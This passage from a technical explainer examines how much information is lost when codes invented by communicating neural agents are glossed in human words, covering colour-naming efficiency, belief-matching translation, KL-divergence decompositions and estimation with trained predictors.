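For the scout's three yes-or-no facts, the distortion can be the number of bits lost, and the length the number of words. If a gloss always states a fact in two words, as in "load heavy" or "load light", the loss falls from 3 bits with no words to 2 with two words, 1 with four and 0 with six. A translator can halve the average length by mentioning a fact only when it is bad news, provided the reader knows that any fact left out is good news. The table shows the loss and average length for this style, first for the original warehouse and then for the one where the battery is low on only one trip in eight.

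| Troubles the gloss mentions | Words, battery low half the time | Loss (bits) | Words, battery low one trip in eight | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.54 |
| Low battery | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Low battery, blocked aisle | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Low battery, blocked aisle, heavy load | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

In the original warehouse, each word removes one bit of uncertainty on average, so the plot is a straight line. In the other warehouse, the plot starts more steeply because the battery warning is rare and so uses only a quarter of a word on average, but removes 0.54 bits. After that, the slope is one bit per word. A translator short of space should begin with the facts that remove the most uncertainty per word.

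The original four-word glosses lose one bit that glosses averaging three words could have kept, so with a budget of four words, that entire loss is avoidable.

### How close human colour words come to the limit

Human vocabularies involve the same trade, and linguists have measured it. Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay defined the *communicative cost* of a vocabulary as the average divergence between what a speaker has in mind and what a listener infers from the word. As Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, write it, the divergence between the speaker's belief *m* and the listener's belief $\hat m$ is

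$$D[m\,\|\,\hat m]=\sum_x m(x)\log_2\frac{m(x)}{\hat m(x)}.$$

The cost is zero when the speaker's and listener's beliefs are identical. Regier, Kemp and Kay assumed a speaker who is certain of the exact colour, in which case the cost is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the listener gives to that colour. The scout is also certain of the state, and a reader of its gloss gives the true state a probability of one half, so the cost is 1 bit, the same as the loss.

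Zaslavsky and colleagues allow for a speaker whose perception is imprecise, so that each colour evokes a bell-shaped spread of belief over similar colours. Let this belief play the part of the message *M*, the word the part of the gloss *G*, and the colour the part of the state *X*. For an ideal listener the average cost is then $I(M;X)-I(G;X)$, which is the loss formula for a translator who sees only the message. They also put a price on the vocabulary's *complexity*, $I(M;G)$, the number of bits that words carry about the speaker's belief. An efficient vocabulary minimises

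$$I(M;G)-\beta\,I(G;X),$$

where β sets how much accuracy is worth relative to simplicity. With β at 1 the best vocabulary has a single word for everything, and with β very large it has a separate word for every colour. The values in between trace a curve of the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. This method is the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999.

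The data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and from a similar survey of American English. The languages had between 3 and 11 major colour terms, which makes much of the loss unavoidable. The researchers estimated how often speakers need to refer to each chip, and the entropy of that distribution is 7.41 bits. Eleven terms convey at most 3.46 bits, so a listener who hears one still lacks at least 3.95 bits about the exact chip. With three terms, the listener lacks at least 5.8 bits. Much of the missing information only distinguishes shades that look almost alike, which is a good reason to compare beliefs rather than chips.

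The avoidable part of the loss is small. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compared each language's colour vocabulary with the best possible vocabulary of equal complexity. The languages were less accurate by 0.18 bits on average. Compared with the best vocabulary with the same number of frequent terms, they were less accurate by 0.70 bits. Much of this difference arises because people name borderline colours inconsistently, whereas the most accurate vocabulary of a given size has sharp boundaries. Blurred boundaries reduce accuracy, but they also reduce complexity, so the shortfall they cause is much smaller when vocabularies are matched on complexity than when they are matched on number of terms.

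Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any sensible colour vocabulary would score well by making 39 artificial variants of each language, shifting its categories around the colour wheel. In 93 percent of languages, the real vocabulary achieved a better trade-off than every variant, and in the rest it beat most of them.

The number of words in a vocabulary is an unreliable guide to how much information it conveys. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six major colour categories, so those categories can convey at most 2.58 bits in either language. But Dyimini has higher complexity because its speakers have a clear category for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about those shades. The theory predicts the amount of loss better than it predicts which colours share a word. It predicts that yellow emerges first as vocabularies grow, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey are built around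 black, white and red.

The best-fitting β was about 1.03. At that point on the curve, one more bit of complexity would add roughly 0.97 bits of accuracy, so these vocabularies leave out distinctions that extra words could convey with little waste. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the same framework to person systems, demonstratives and tense, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) extends it to kinship terms.

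### Colour codes that agents invent

Codes learned by neural networks are similarly efficient. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of networks play a reference game with the same 330 color chips, one distractor per round and a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols. The experimenters varied how similar the target and the distractor could be, and obtained 60 successful codes.

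The speaker had more than enough symbols to give every chip its own. Yet the codes had complexities of only 0.84 to 2.8 bits, within the human range, and were close to the theoretical limit. The agents also lost some accuracy. In the hardest version, they won 95 percent of games with their most successful code, which had a complexity of 2.50 bits. A code the researchers built by clustering similar colours won every game but had a complexity of 5.39 bits. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) also reports near-optimal codes, in a game where the listener had to reconstruct the colour from the message alone.

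English has eleven basic colour terms, which can carry up to 3.46 bits, so the number of terms alone doesn't force any loss of the 2.8 bits in these codes. A translation can still lose information if a signal doesn't match any single term. For example, a signal that covers shades on both sides of the border between blue and green needs a paraphrase such as "blue-green".

Other tasks need more bits. In a second game by Kharitonov and colleagues, the sender saw pictures of two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name the pair's class. The number of classes ranged from 2 to 100. The senders conveyed close to the minimum for the task, well below the 10 bits their vocabulary allowed, presumably because they classified the picture themselves and sent only the label. For 100 equally common classes, the minimum is 6.6 bits, and a menu of 25 phrases would lose at least 2 of them, however skilled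 the translator.

The codes' economy also depends on discrete symbols. When Chaabouni and colleagues trained the speakers with more nearly continuous signals, the codes became more complex than human colour vocabularies and eventually inefficient, even though the speakers used single symbols again in the test. A fixed set of colour words would lose more of the information in such codes.

### Why richer codes can be harder to translate

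A code that agents learn only by winning games may divide the world in ways that are useful for little besides the game. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If only driving straight matters, the best code has one word for "straight" and one for "veering". If the driver should be able to infer the angle as well as possible, the words should split the circle in half, for instance into left and right. The second code is worse for driving straight but useful for other tasks, such as making a turn.

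Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), trained agents on both aims, with a charge for complexity. The agents maximised

$$\lambda_U\times\text{reward}-\lambda_I\times\text{communicative cost}-\lambda_C\times\text{complexity},$$

where the three weights are set by the experimenter. The speaker turned its input into a slightly random point in a space, then sent whichever vector from a learned list lay nearest. Raising $\lambda_C$ made it use fewer of the available vectors.

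They then compared human colour vocabularies with the most similar agent codes, using a score that is 0 for equivalent naming patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.16 for agents trained on all three terms and 0.42 for agents trained on reward alone. The reward-only agents settled into a narrow range of codes, so part of the gap probably arose because none of their codes matched the simpler or richer human vocabularies.

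The same group tested translation directly in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022). They paired simulated English speakers with trained agent listeners and translated the English into the agents' code. Teams performed better with more complex codes, but only until the code was about as complex as the English. This makes sense because if the agents have three signals for shades that English speakers all call "blue", the translator cannot tell from the word which signal to use. For translation from the agents' code into those same English words, the counting bound implies that once the words carry as much information as they can, every further bit in the code adds a bit of unavoidable loss.

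Pressure to be informative has mixed effects on translation. In later work, Tucker and colleagues used 25,000 photographs, each named by about 36 English speakers. Agents under more pressure to be informative communicated better about kinds of pictures they had never seen in training. But their communication aligned most closely with English only when its complexity was limited.

Levy and colleagues' own translations led them to a similar hypothesis, that a code is harder to translate when its individual symbols carry more detail. When the distractors came from the target's broad group, the agents developed a richer code than when the distractors came from its exact category, but the translations scored lower. The scoring may have contributed to this result, because it gave no credit for details that the human captions left out.

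## Comparing what a listener believes after the message and after the gloss

Human captions are an unreliable standard for a gloss, so an alternative is to compare the listener's beliefs instead of the wording. The loss is the difference between the probabilities a listener assigns to the possible states after receiving the message and after reading the gloss, and it is zero if they are the same. Andreas and colleagues built their dictionary for colours, birds and cars on this idea.

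### The belief a message produces

In formal semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations in which it is true. No one has specified truth conditions for a vector of 64 numbers, but an agent sends a given vector more often in some situations than in others, and a listener who knows these habits can infer which situations are likely. Andreas and colleagues treat the listener's resulting belief about the situation as the message's meaning.

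Let *x* be the speaker's state, *m* the message and *c* whatever the listener can already see. The belief is

$$\beta(m,c)=p(x\mid m,c)=\frac{p(m\mid x)\,p(x,c)}{\sum_{x'}p(m\mid x')\,p(x',c)}.$$

The numerator multiplies how often the speaker sends *m* in state *x* by how often that state occurs together with what the listener sees. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it also works for a phrase *g* if we replace how often the agent sends *m* in state *x* with how often people say *g* in that state.

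Suppose people describing the warehouse say "heavy load" for 90 percent of heavy loads and 10 percent of light ones. A dispatcher who expects both kinds equally often and hears the phrase should believe the load is heavy with probability 0.9. If a second dispatcher's delivery list shows that only a quarter of the loads are heavy, that dispatcher should arrive at 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075), or 0.75. Because the same phrase produces different beliefs in different contexts, a translation has to produce the same belief as the message in all the contexts where the two occur.

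The formula describes an idealised listener. People and trained networks do not explicitly calculate such probabilities, but Andreas and colleagues rely on earlier findings that both behave roughly as if they followed the formula.

### Choosing the phrase with the lowest score

The distance between two beliefs is the divergence that Zaslavsky and colleagues applied to colour words, usually called the *Kullback–Leibler* or *KL divergence*. The score of a phrase as a translation is the average of this divergence over situations:

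$$q(m,g)=\sum_{x,c}p(x,c\mid m,g)\;D\big[\beta(m,c)\,\|\,\beta(g,c)\big].$$

The weight of a situation is proportional to $p(x,c)\,p(m\mid x)\,p(g\mid x)$. A situation therefore counts most when it is common, the agent is likely to send the message in it, and a person is likely to say the phrase in it. A score of zero means that the message and the phrase produce identical beliefs wherever both occur.

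Real games have far too many situations to sum over, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score from samples:

1. Draw a set of situations from the game, each with a speaker's state and a listener's view. For each one, draw some other states that the same view would allow, as distractors.
2. For a candidate phrase, weight each situation by the probability that the agent would send the message there, times the probability that a person would say the phrase there.
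3. In each situation, calculate the listener's belief over the true state and the distractors, once from the message and once from the phrase, and take the divergence.
4. Average the divergences using the weights.
5. Repeat for every phrase in the inventory and keep the one with the lowest average.

A toy example in Andreas and colleagues' conference slides scores possible translations of one driving message. "After you" scores 9.7, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "going north" 0.5 and "I'm done" 0.2, so "I'm done" is chosen because it has the lowest score.

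The second step requires the probability of a particular vector in a particular state, which cannot be estimated by counting because an exact vector almost never recurs. The researchers added random noise to every message during training, which spreads each one over a neighbourhood of similar vectors. They then trained a small network to imitate the agent and used it to estimate the probabilities. For phrases, they used a similar network trained on records of what people said.

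Andreas and colleagues used short inventories. The colour inventory contained every word that appeared at least five times in their data, the bird inventory contained the 50 most common two-word phrases, and the driving inventory contained every message that people had sent more than three times. The procedure always returns the best-scoring phrase on the list, even when nothing on the list comes close to the message, so anyone using such a dictionary should check the score as well as the phrase.

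### Why the most frequent phrase can be a bad gloss

A more conventional method, adapted from machine translation, picks the phrase $g$ that maximises $p(g\mid m)$, the probability that a person says $g$ in the situations where the agent sends message $m$. It fails when people's most common phrases convey little.

Suppose one of the scout's signals means that the battery is low, which happens on one trip in eight. People making the same trips say "on my way" 80 percent of the time, whatever the battery level. On the other 20 percent of low-battery trips they say "battery low", which they never say on other trips. The co-occurrence method translates the signal as "on my way", because people say that four times as often as "battery low" on low-battery trips. But a listener who hears "on my way" still gives a low battery a probability of one in eight, so the divergence from the belief the signal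 produces is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, compared with zero for "battery low".

A related problem arises when speakers use different strategies. In the slides' example, some speakers respond to a difficult mathematical formula with "not sure" and others with "yes". Both answers occur in the same situation, so the co-occurrence method would treat them as translations of each other.

Andreas and colleagues prove that belief matching avoids this under certain conditions. Suppose people use several strategies, each with its own vocabulary. For example, some drivers report absolute positions and others relative ones. If the phrases of one strategy produce exactly the same beliefs as the agent's messages, and the phrases of the others do not, the method chooses phrases only from the matching strategy, however few people use it. The guarantee requires an exact match, and a learned code may contain messages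 that no human phrase matches exactly.

### From a difference in beliefs to bits lost

The average divergence has a direct connection to the residual information, $I(X;M\mid G)$. Suppose, as before, that the translator sees only the message. Let $r(x\mid g)$ be the probability that an actual reader gives to state *x* after reading gloss *g*. The average divergence from the belief that the message justifies is

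$$L=\sum_{m,g}p(m,g)\sum_x p(x\mid m)\log_2\frac{p(x\mid m)}{r(x\mid g)}.$$

Now bring in $p(x\mid g)$, the frequency with which state *x* really occurs when the gloss is *g*. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

$$L=\sum_{x,m,g}p(x,m,g)\log_2\frac{p(x\mid m)}{p(x\mid g)}+\sum_{x,g}p(x,g)\log_2\frac{p(x\mid g)}{r(x\mid g)}.$$

This step uses $p(m,g)\,p(x\mid m)=p(x,m,g)$, which holds because the gloss adds nothing for someone who has the message. The first sum is $H(X\mid G)-H(X\mid M)$, which equals the residual information. The second is the average divergence between the true frequencies and the reader's probabilities. So

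$$L=I(X;M\mid G)+\sum_g p(g)\,D\big[p(\cdot\mid g)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid g)\big].$$

The last term, the *misreading error*, is never negative. It is zero for a *calibrated* reader, one whose probabilities match the true frequencies for every gloss. The average divergence therefore equals the residual information for a calibrated reader and is larger for any other reader. The same proof works for a listener who has context if every probability is conditioned on that context.

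A calibrated reader loses 1 bit from the scout's glosses because they omit the battery's state. Suppose another reader assumes that a gloss would include a low battery, and so gives "battery fine" a probability of 0.9 whenever the gloss omits it. The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, when the battery is fine, and $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits, when it is low. The two cases are equally common, so the average is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit comes from omission and 0.74 from misreading.

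*The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives the result for a calibrated reader, which it calls the optimal decoder. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek set out to preserve as much relevant information as possible, and derived KL divergence as the measure of distortion rather than choosing it in advance. This is a good reason to prefer it to other distances between beliefs when measuring lost information.

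Researchers who evaluate forecasts use nearly the same split. *Beyond calibration* (2022) divides a classifier's avoidable error into a calibration loss and a *grouping loss*, which arises when the classifier gives the same probabilities to cases whose true probabilities differ. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) has an example in which the true probability of an event is 0.9 in half of cases and 0.1 in the other half, while the forecast is always 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but it loses 0.53 bits per case.

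Forecasters use "calibrated" more loosely than the proof above does. They group cases by the probabilities the reader states, so a reader who ignores every gloss and always reports the overall frequencies counts as calibrated. They would attribute that reader's whole shortfall to grouping loss. Here the shortfall is split into information the gloss omitted and information the reader failed to use, which is more useful for judging a translator. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* points out that recalibration cannot directly reduce the grouping loss. Likewise, teaching readers how a translator uses its phrases can remove the loss from misreading, but only a better gloss can reduce the residual information.

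The score *q* combines the two losses. It is computed for a reader who takes each phrase as people in the game use it, which may differ from how the translator uses it. In the earlier scheme of four short phrases, for example, a literal reader of "Load heavy" lacks the extra bit because they misread the phrase.

### Omissions and additions have different costs

KL divergence depends on which belief comes first. Signal 1 identifies one state, and its gloss leaves two equally likely. With the belief from the signal first, the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 bit. With the belief from the gloss first, it is infinite, because one state has probability 0.5 after the gloss and zero after the signal, and the formula divides the first by the second.

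| Fault in the gloss | States left by message | States left by gloss | Divergence, message first | Divergence, gloss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 | 2 | 1 bit | infinite |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | infinite | 1 bit |
| Misstatement | 1 | 1, a different one | infinite | infinite |

Andreas and colleagues put the belief after the message first in the divergence. In that order, the size of a finite divergence measures how incomplete the gloss is, and an infinite divergence shows that the gloss is imprecise because it rules out something the message leaves open. With the belief after the gloss first, a finite divergence measures imprecision and an infinite one shows incompleteness.

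A translator that minimises the message-first divergence will therefore use vague phrases rather than specific ones that might be wrong. For the scout, an empty gloss gives a divergence of 3 bits, while a single unjustified detail makes the divergence infinite if the reader fully believes it. The uninformative sentence "the model is processing text" would score better than a rich description with one such invented detail.

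This order of comparison also catches inventions, which the information measures missed. An ordinary reader of Levy and colleagues' translation with the added "and a mouse" may believe in the mouse. If the list of states includes whether a mouse is present, that reader gives zero probability to pictures that the message leaves open, and the divergence is infinite. (For a calibrated reader of a translator that sees only the message, the message-first divergence is always finite.)

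An infinite divergence is awkward to average, and real readers are seldom completely certain. Suppose the message leaves two equally likely states and the gloss seems to rule one out, but the reader still gives that state a probability of 1 percent. The message-first divergence is then 2.3 bits. If the reader gives it one chance in a million, the divergence is 9 bits. Models of readers usually include a small minimum probability to avoid zeros, so the experimenter's choice of minimum can largely determine the penalty when a gloss adds information.

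A gloss can also omit and add information at the same time. The gloss written with the help of the ceiling camera left out the battery and added the wet floor, so its divergence is infinite in both orders. The terms $I(X;M\mid G)$ and $I(X;G\mid M)$, at 1 bit each, describe the exchange better. Computing the divergence separately for each fact also helps, because it identifies the battery as the omission and the floor as the addition.

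### When matching beliefs leads to good actions

Matching beliefs does not directly optimise the listener's actions, but Andreas and colleagues prove that it limits the loss of reward in an idealised game where the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the listener takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the score is at most *D*, using the translation instead of the original message reduces the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

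The proof uses the *total variation distance* δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. This replacement is applied twice, first to value the original listener's action under the belief after the gloss, and then to value the new listener's action under the belief after the message. The two changes total at most 2δ, which is at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

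This guarantee is weak for losses of ordinary size. The formula measures *D* with natural logarithms, so a divergence of 1 bit is 0.69 in its units and allows a fall of 1.18, more than the whole range of the reward. To guarantee a fall of no more than 0.1, the divergence must be below about 0.007 bits. (The proof also averages the reward over all contexts but the score over contexts where both message and phrase occur, so strictly the two averages have to agree.)

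Andreas and colleagues use three shapes to show that preserving a listener's belief can conflict with producing the right action. One language has separate words for a square, a hexagon and a circle. The other has only "few", for the few-sided square, and "many", for the hexagon and the circle. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size, and only the circle is small. "Many" is the translation of "hexagon" that best preserves belief, with a loss of 1 bit because the hexagon and the circle remain equally likely. But a listener who hears "many" can only guess which lever to pull. A listener who hears "few" pulls the correct lever for the wrong reason, believing the shape is a square. "Few" is therefore better for making the machine work, while "many" is better for helping a person understand the speaker, which is the aim Andreas and colleagues chose.

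### Results for colours, birds and cars

The three games varied in difficulty. The colour and bird games were reference games with two colours or two photographs to choose between. For the driving game, the researchers recorded 382 games between paid workers steering cars around an 8-by-8 grid. The researchers told them they were in thick fog with another car they could not see, and the software limited each message to three words.

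To test a translation, Andreas and colleagues showed a listener the gloss and two states, and asked which state the speaker had been in. Random guesses would be right half the time. When the gloss was in English, the listener was usually a "model human", a simple program trained on the human data to score how well a phrase fits a state, ignoring word order.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
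|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, untranslated | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to model human, untranslated | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model human, by co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model human, by belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Person to agent, by co-occurrence | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent, by belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching did better than co-occurrence in every game and in both directions. These comparisons keep the messages, the inventory and the listener fixed, so the improvement must come from the choice of phrase. For driving messages translated into English, the improvement was 12 percentage points.

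The drop from 0.85 between agents to 0.57 through the gloss is harder to interpret, because the listener changes along with the message. Some of the 28 points may come from distinctions that no phrase in the inventory expresses, some from the translator picking the wrong phrase, and some from the model human misreading a good one. The 0.77 figure measures how well the model human understands what people say about driving, but people may have been describing different things from the agents, so it does not settle how much the listener contributes to the drop. An experimenter could begin to separate these causes by calculating the best accuracy that any reader of the same glosses could reach.

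Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed to reach each accuracy. If the two states are equally likely, an accuracy of 0.85 requires at least 0.39 bits about which one is correct, and 0.57 requires only 0.014 bits. The driving glosses may have conveyed much more than that, since a poor reader can miss most of the information in a gloss. The scores show that some information survived translation, but they don't set an upper limit on how much.

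In the colour game, the model human scored slightly higher with translated agent messages (0.86) than with people's own words (0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective strategy than people use, and that translation preserved it. The test may also have favoured the translator, which selected phrases using a model of human speech trained on the same kind of data as the model human. It may therefore have avoided the idiosyncratic names that real speakers sometimes give to colours.

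Andreas and colleagues report that the model human matched real people's judgments 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for both birds and driving. With two options, unrelated guesses would agree half the time. If the 77 percent applied to the driving glosses, real readers could have scored anywhere from 0.34 to 0.80 where the model human scored 0.57. However, the three percentages are identical to the model human's accuracy on people's own messages, so they may instead measure how often it identified the state a person was describing. In that case, they do not show how people would read a translated message.

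The researchers also used the driving game to test behaviour. They replayed a recorded person's moves and messages while an agent drove the other car and received translations of those messages. The agent's average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.54 with belief matching, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own code. The completion rate was 0.64 with random translations and 0.67 with either of the other methods, so completing the game is very weak evidence that a translation is good.

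### One set of translations, several scores

Accuracy depends on what counts as a match. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) studied a game in which the speaker sees up to 20 objects, some of them marked, and sends a vector from which the listener must identify the marked ones. They compared each vector with what people had said about the same scene. Checking only that scene would have shown little, since any two successful descriptions pick out the same objects there, even if their meanings differ. For example, "the red ones" and "the circles" are equivalent in a scene where every red object is a circle and every circle is red.

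They therefore applied each vector and each human description to many other scenes. The listener network and the human description agreed on 92 percent of individual objects. The two agreed on every object in 63 percent of scenes, but on every object in every scene tested for only 35 percent of the vector-description pairs. Random decisions would have agreed on half the objects and almost no complete scenes. These figures all describe the same messages, so agents and people can agree on 92 percent of objects even when most messages differ in meaning from their descriptions.

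UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a 2025 project that built on this game, trained a translator to write out the rule behind each selection. Every scene had five objects, which varied in colour, shape and outline thickness. The 72 possible rules included "blue", "not red" and "red and circle". The speaker network saw the scene and the selected objects and produced a vector of 12 numbers, from which the listener network correctly judged 99.56 percent of cases. A separate network then translated the vector into three tokens from a vocabulary of 13. Its accuracy was:

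- 38 percent if the rule had to be exactly the one that generated the selection
- 43 percent if any rule that picked out the same objects in that scene was acceptable
- 51 percent if the rule only had to include all the selected objects, even if it included others.

The 38 percent figure is partly unfair to the translator because the speaker saw the selection but not the rule. When several rules fit the same selection, the vector cannot show which one generated it, so some of the "errors" concern information that was never in the message. The 43 percent figure may be too generous because, as Andreas and Klein note, rules with quite different meanings will often select the same objects when there are only five.

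The 51 percent figure counts omissions as correct, such as writing "blue" for "blue and circle", but counts rules that are too narrow as wrong. Similarly, the message-first divergence is finite for an omission and infinite for an addition. A rule broad enough to include every object would always count as correct, even though it would give the reader no information.

Much of the failure occurred because only 61 percent of the translator's outputs were valid rules. The rest were incoherent strings of tokens. UniReps attributes these to the translator's design, which predicted each token independently of the others. If that is right, this part of the loss is avoidable. Among the valid outputs, 71 percent picked out the right objects and 84 percent included all of them. These percentages may overstate the translator's accuracy, because it may have produced valid rules mainly for the easier messages.

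The vectors probably also contained information that no rule expresses. After subtracting the average vector, UniReps found a mean cosine similarity of 0.25 between vectors for the same rule, where 1 means the same direction, and −0.07 between vectors for different rules. Both sets of values varied widely, but vectors that represented only the rule should have scored close to 1 when the rule was the same. UniReps suggests that the extra information might describe the particular scene or the number of objects selected. A translator that can write only rules would lose all of this information, and the three accuracy figures would not show the loss.

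## Estimating the loss with trained listeners

The formula for residual information requires the probability of each state given each message and gloss. Counting gives these probabilities for the scout's eight signals, but not for vectors or free-text glosses, which almost never recur. A model trained to predict the state from whatever a listener receives can estimate them instead. Its errors on new reports show how much uncertainty remains.

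### Two predictors and the gap between them

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record many reports, each made up of a state, the message the sender chose and the gloss of that message. Set some of them aside as held-out data.
2. On the remaining reports, train predictor A to give a probability to every state from the gloss alone.
3. Train predictor B, with the same design, on the gloss and the message together.
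4. On the held-out reports, calculate each predictor's *log loss*, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true state.
5. Subtract B's log loss from A's. The gap is the estimate of $I(X;M\mid G)$.

If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the two predictors' probabilities and there are *N* held-out reports, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q_B(x_i\mid g_i,m_i)}{q_A(x_i\mid g_i)}.$$

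A predictor that had learned the scout's glosses perfectly would give a probability of one half to each of the two states a gloss leaves open, for a log loss of 1 bit. A predictor that also received the signals would name the state with certainty, for a log loss of zero. The gap would then be 1 bit, which is the true loss. Trained predictors fall short of this, as in these four held-out reports from an invented test:

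| Signal sent | A's probability for the true state | A's loss (bits) | B's probability for the true state | B's loss (bits) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.32 | −0.32 |

A's average loss is 1.00 bits and B's is 0.44, so the gap is 0.56 bits, well under the true figure. B has not learned signal 6 properly, and it had a higher loss on that signal than A, which split its probability between possible signals. Because the gap for a single report can be negative like this, only the average gap estimates an amount of information, and a real test would need thousands of reports.

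The same data can also measure information that the translator added. If a third predictor receives only the message, its log loss minus B's estimates $I(X;G\mid M)$, the information about the state that the translator took from sources other than the message.

### Why the gap is an estimate and not a bound

Apart from luck in the sample, a predictor's log loss is never below the true conditional entropy. The excess is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's, just like the misreading error of a human reader. If the two excesses are $e_A$ and $e_B$, then over many reports

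$$\text{gap}=I(X;M\mid G)+e_A-e_B.$$

The two errors bias the gap in opposite directions. In the table nearly all the error is B's, which makes the gloss look more complete than it is. A weak A would make the gloss look less complete. If A read English badly and had a log loss of 1.5 bits, the gap would count half a bit that A had failed to read as lost in translation. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) makes the general point about mutual information that subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

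The excess is never negative, so an experimenter can reduce it by trying several designs for each predictor and keeping the one with the lowest log loss on reports set aside for that choice. If the dictionary is small and the state frequencies are known, the experimenter can also calculate $H(X\mid G)$ exactly and use it in place of A's log loss. Only B's excess then remains, so apart from sampling error, the gap can only understate the information lost.

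Training A separately is also safer than blanking out B's message. *VIG* (2026) estimates how much information a picture gives a model beyond the accompanying text by running the same network with and without the picture. The paper gives three reasons such estimates can be negative: the network's probabilities may be wrong, the network was not trained on text-only input, and low-precision arithmetic adds noise.

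The gap is easiest to test where the true loss is known. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied language-model agents that each held part of the evidence about a yes-or-no outcome. An agent could pass on either its facts or only its estimate of the probability. Such an estimate summarizes the facts rather than translating them, but it can lose information in the same way, and the loss has the same formula. In one task, each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code that was informative only when both bits were known. Chu and Shen calculated the loss from the known probabilities in nine versions of this task. They then measured the gap between the log loss of the combined estimates and that of Qwen3.5-27B when it had read all the evidence. The gap was within 0.020 nats (0.03 bits) of the calculated loss in all nine versions. A smaller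 model from the same family deviated more because it made mistakes both in its own estimates and in reading the full evidence.

### What a finite sample can certify

A cautious experimenter may want a guarantee that the loss is at least some number of bits. McAllester and Stratos proved that such guarantees have a low ceiling. Suppose a method takes *N* samples and returns a number that, whatever the true distribution, is no higher than the mutual information at least 99 percent of the time. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, the number will be at most

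$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

with a probability of at least 96 percent. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so ten thousand reports can certify at most 34 bits, and a million reports 47. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion.

The reason is a version of the birthday paradox. If someone draws $N$ samples from a pool of many more than $N^2$ values, the samples will probably all be different. The same would happen with an infinite pool, so the samples can't be used to distinguish the two. A method guaranteed never to overstate mutual information therefore has to allow for the smaller pool. That pool's entropy is only a little over $2\ln N$ nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

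This ceiling is harmless for a short list of states, because the loss about the state can't exceed the state's entropy. That entropy is 3 bits for the scout and at most 20 bits for a list of twenty yes-or-no facts. The ceiling matters for code loss, the uncertainty about the exact message, which can reach hundreds of bits when the message is a vector. Nobody can certify a loss that large from samples without making assumptions about the distribution.

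An estimate can be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several methods on pairs of random vectors that shared 106.3 nats of information. Subtracting one log loss from another gave an estimate of 104.2 nats, while six methods built on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0. They tuned every method using the known answer, which is not possible with a real code. They also applied the difference method to English sentences and their German translations, and estimated 55 bits of shared information. For sentences paired at random, the estimate was −2.6 bits, although the true value cannot be negative. In that experiment, a loss of two or three bits would have been indistinguishable from error.

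Sampling error in the log losses is easier to control. If a predictor never gives any state a probability below 1 in 1,024, its log loss on any one report is at most 10 bits. A standard formula then gives 95 percent confidence that its measured log loss on 10,000 held-out reports is within 0.14 bits of its long-run value. This does not show whether a better predictor exists.

### Information that a listener can use

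A trained predictor measures what it can extract, and that may be less than what is present. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this into a definition. It starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the listener is able to use, for example all linear models or all networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains for such a listener is the lowest log loss that any member of the family can reach:

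$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid G)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[g](x)\big].$$

The *usable information* is the amount by which the gloss lowers that uncertainty:

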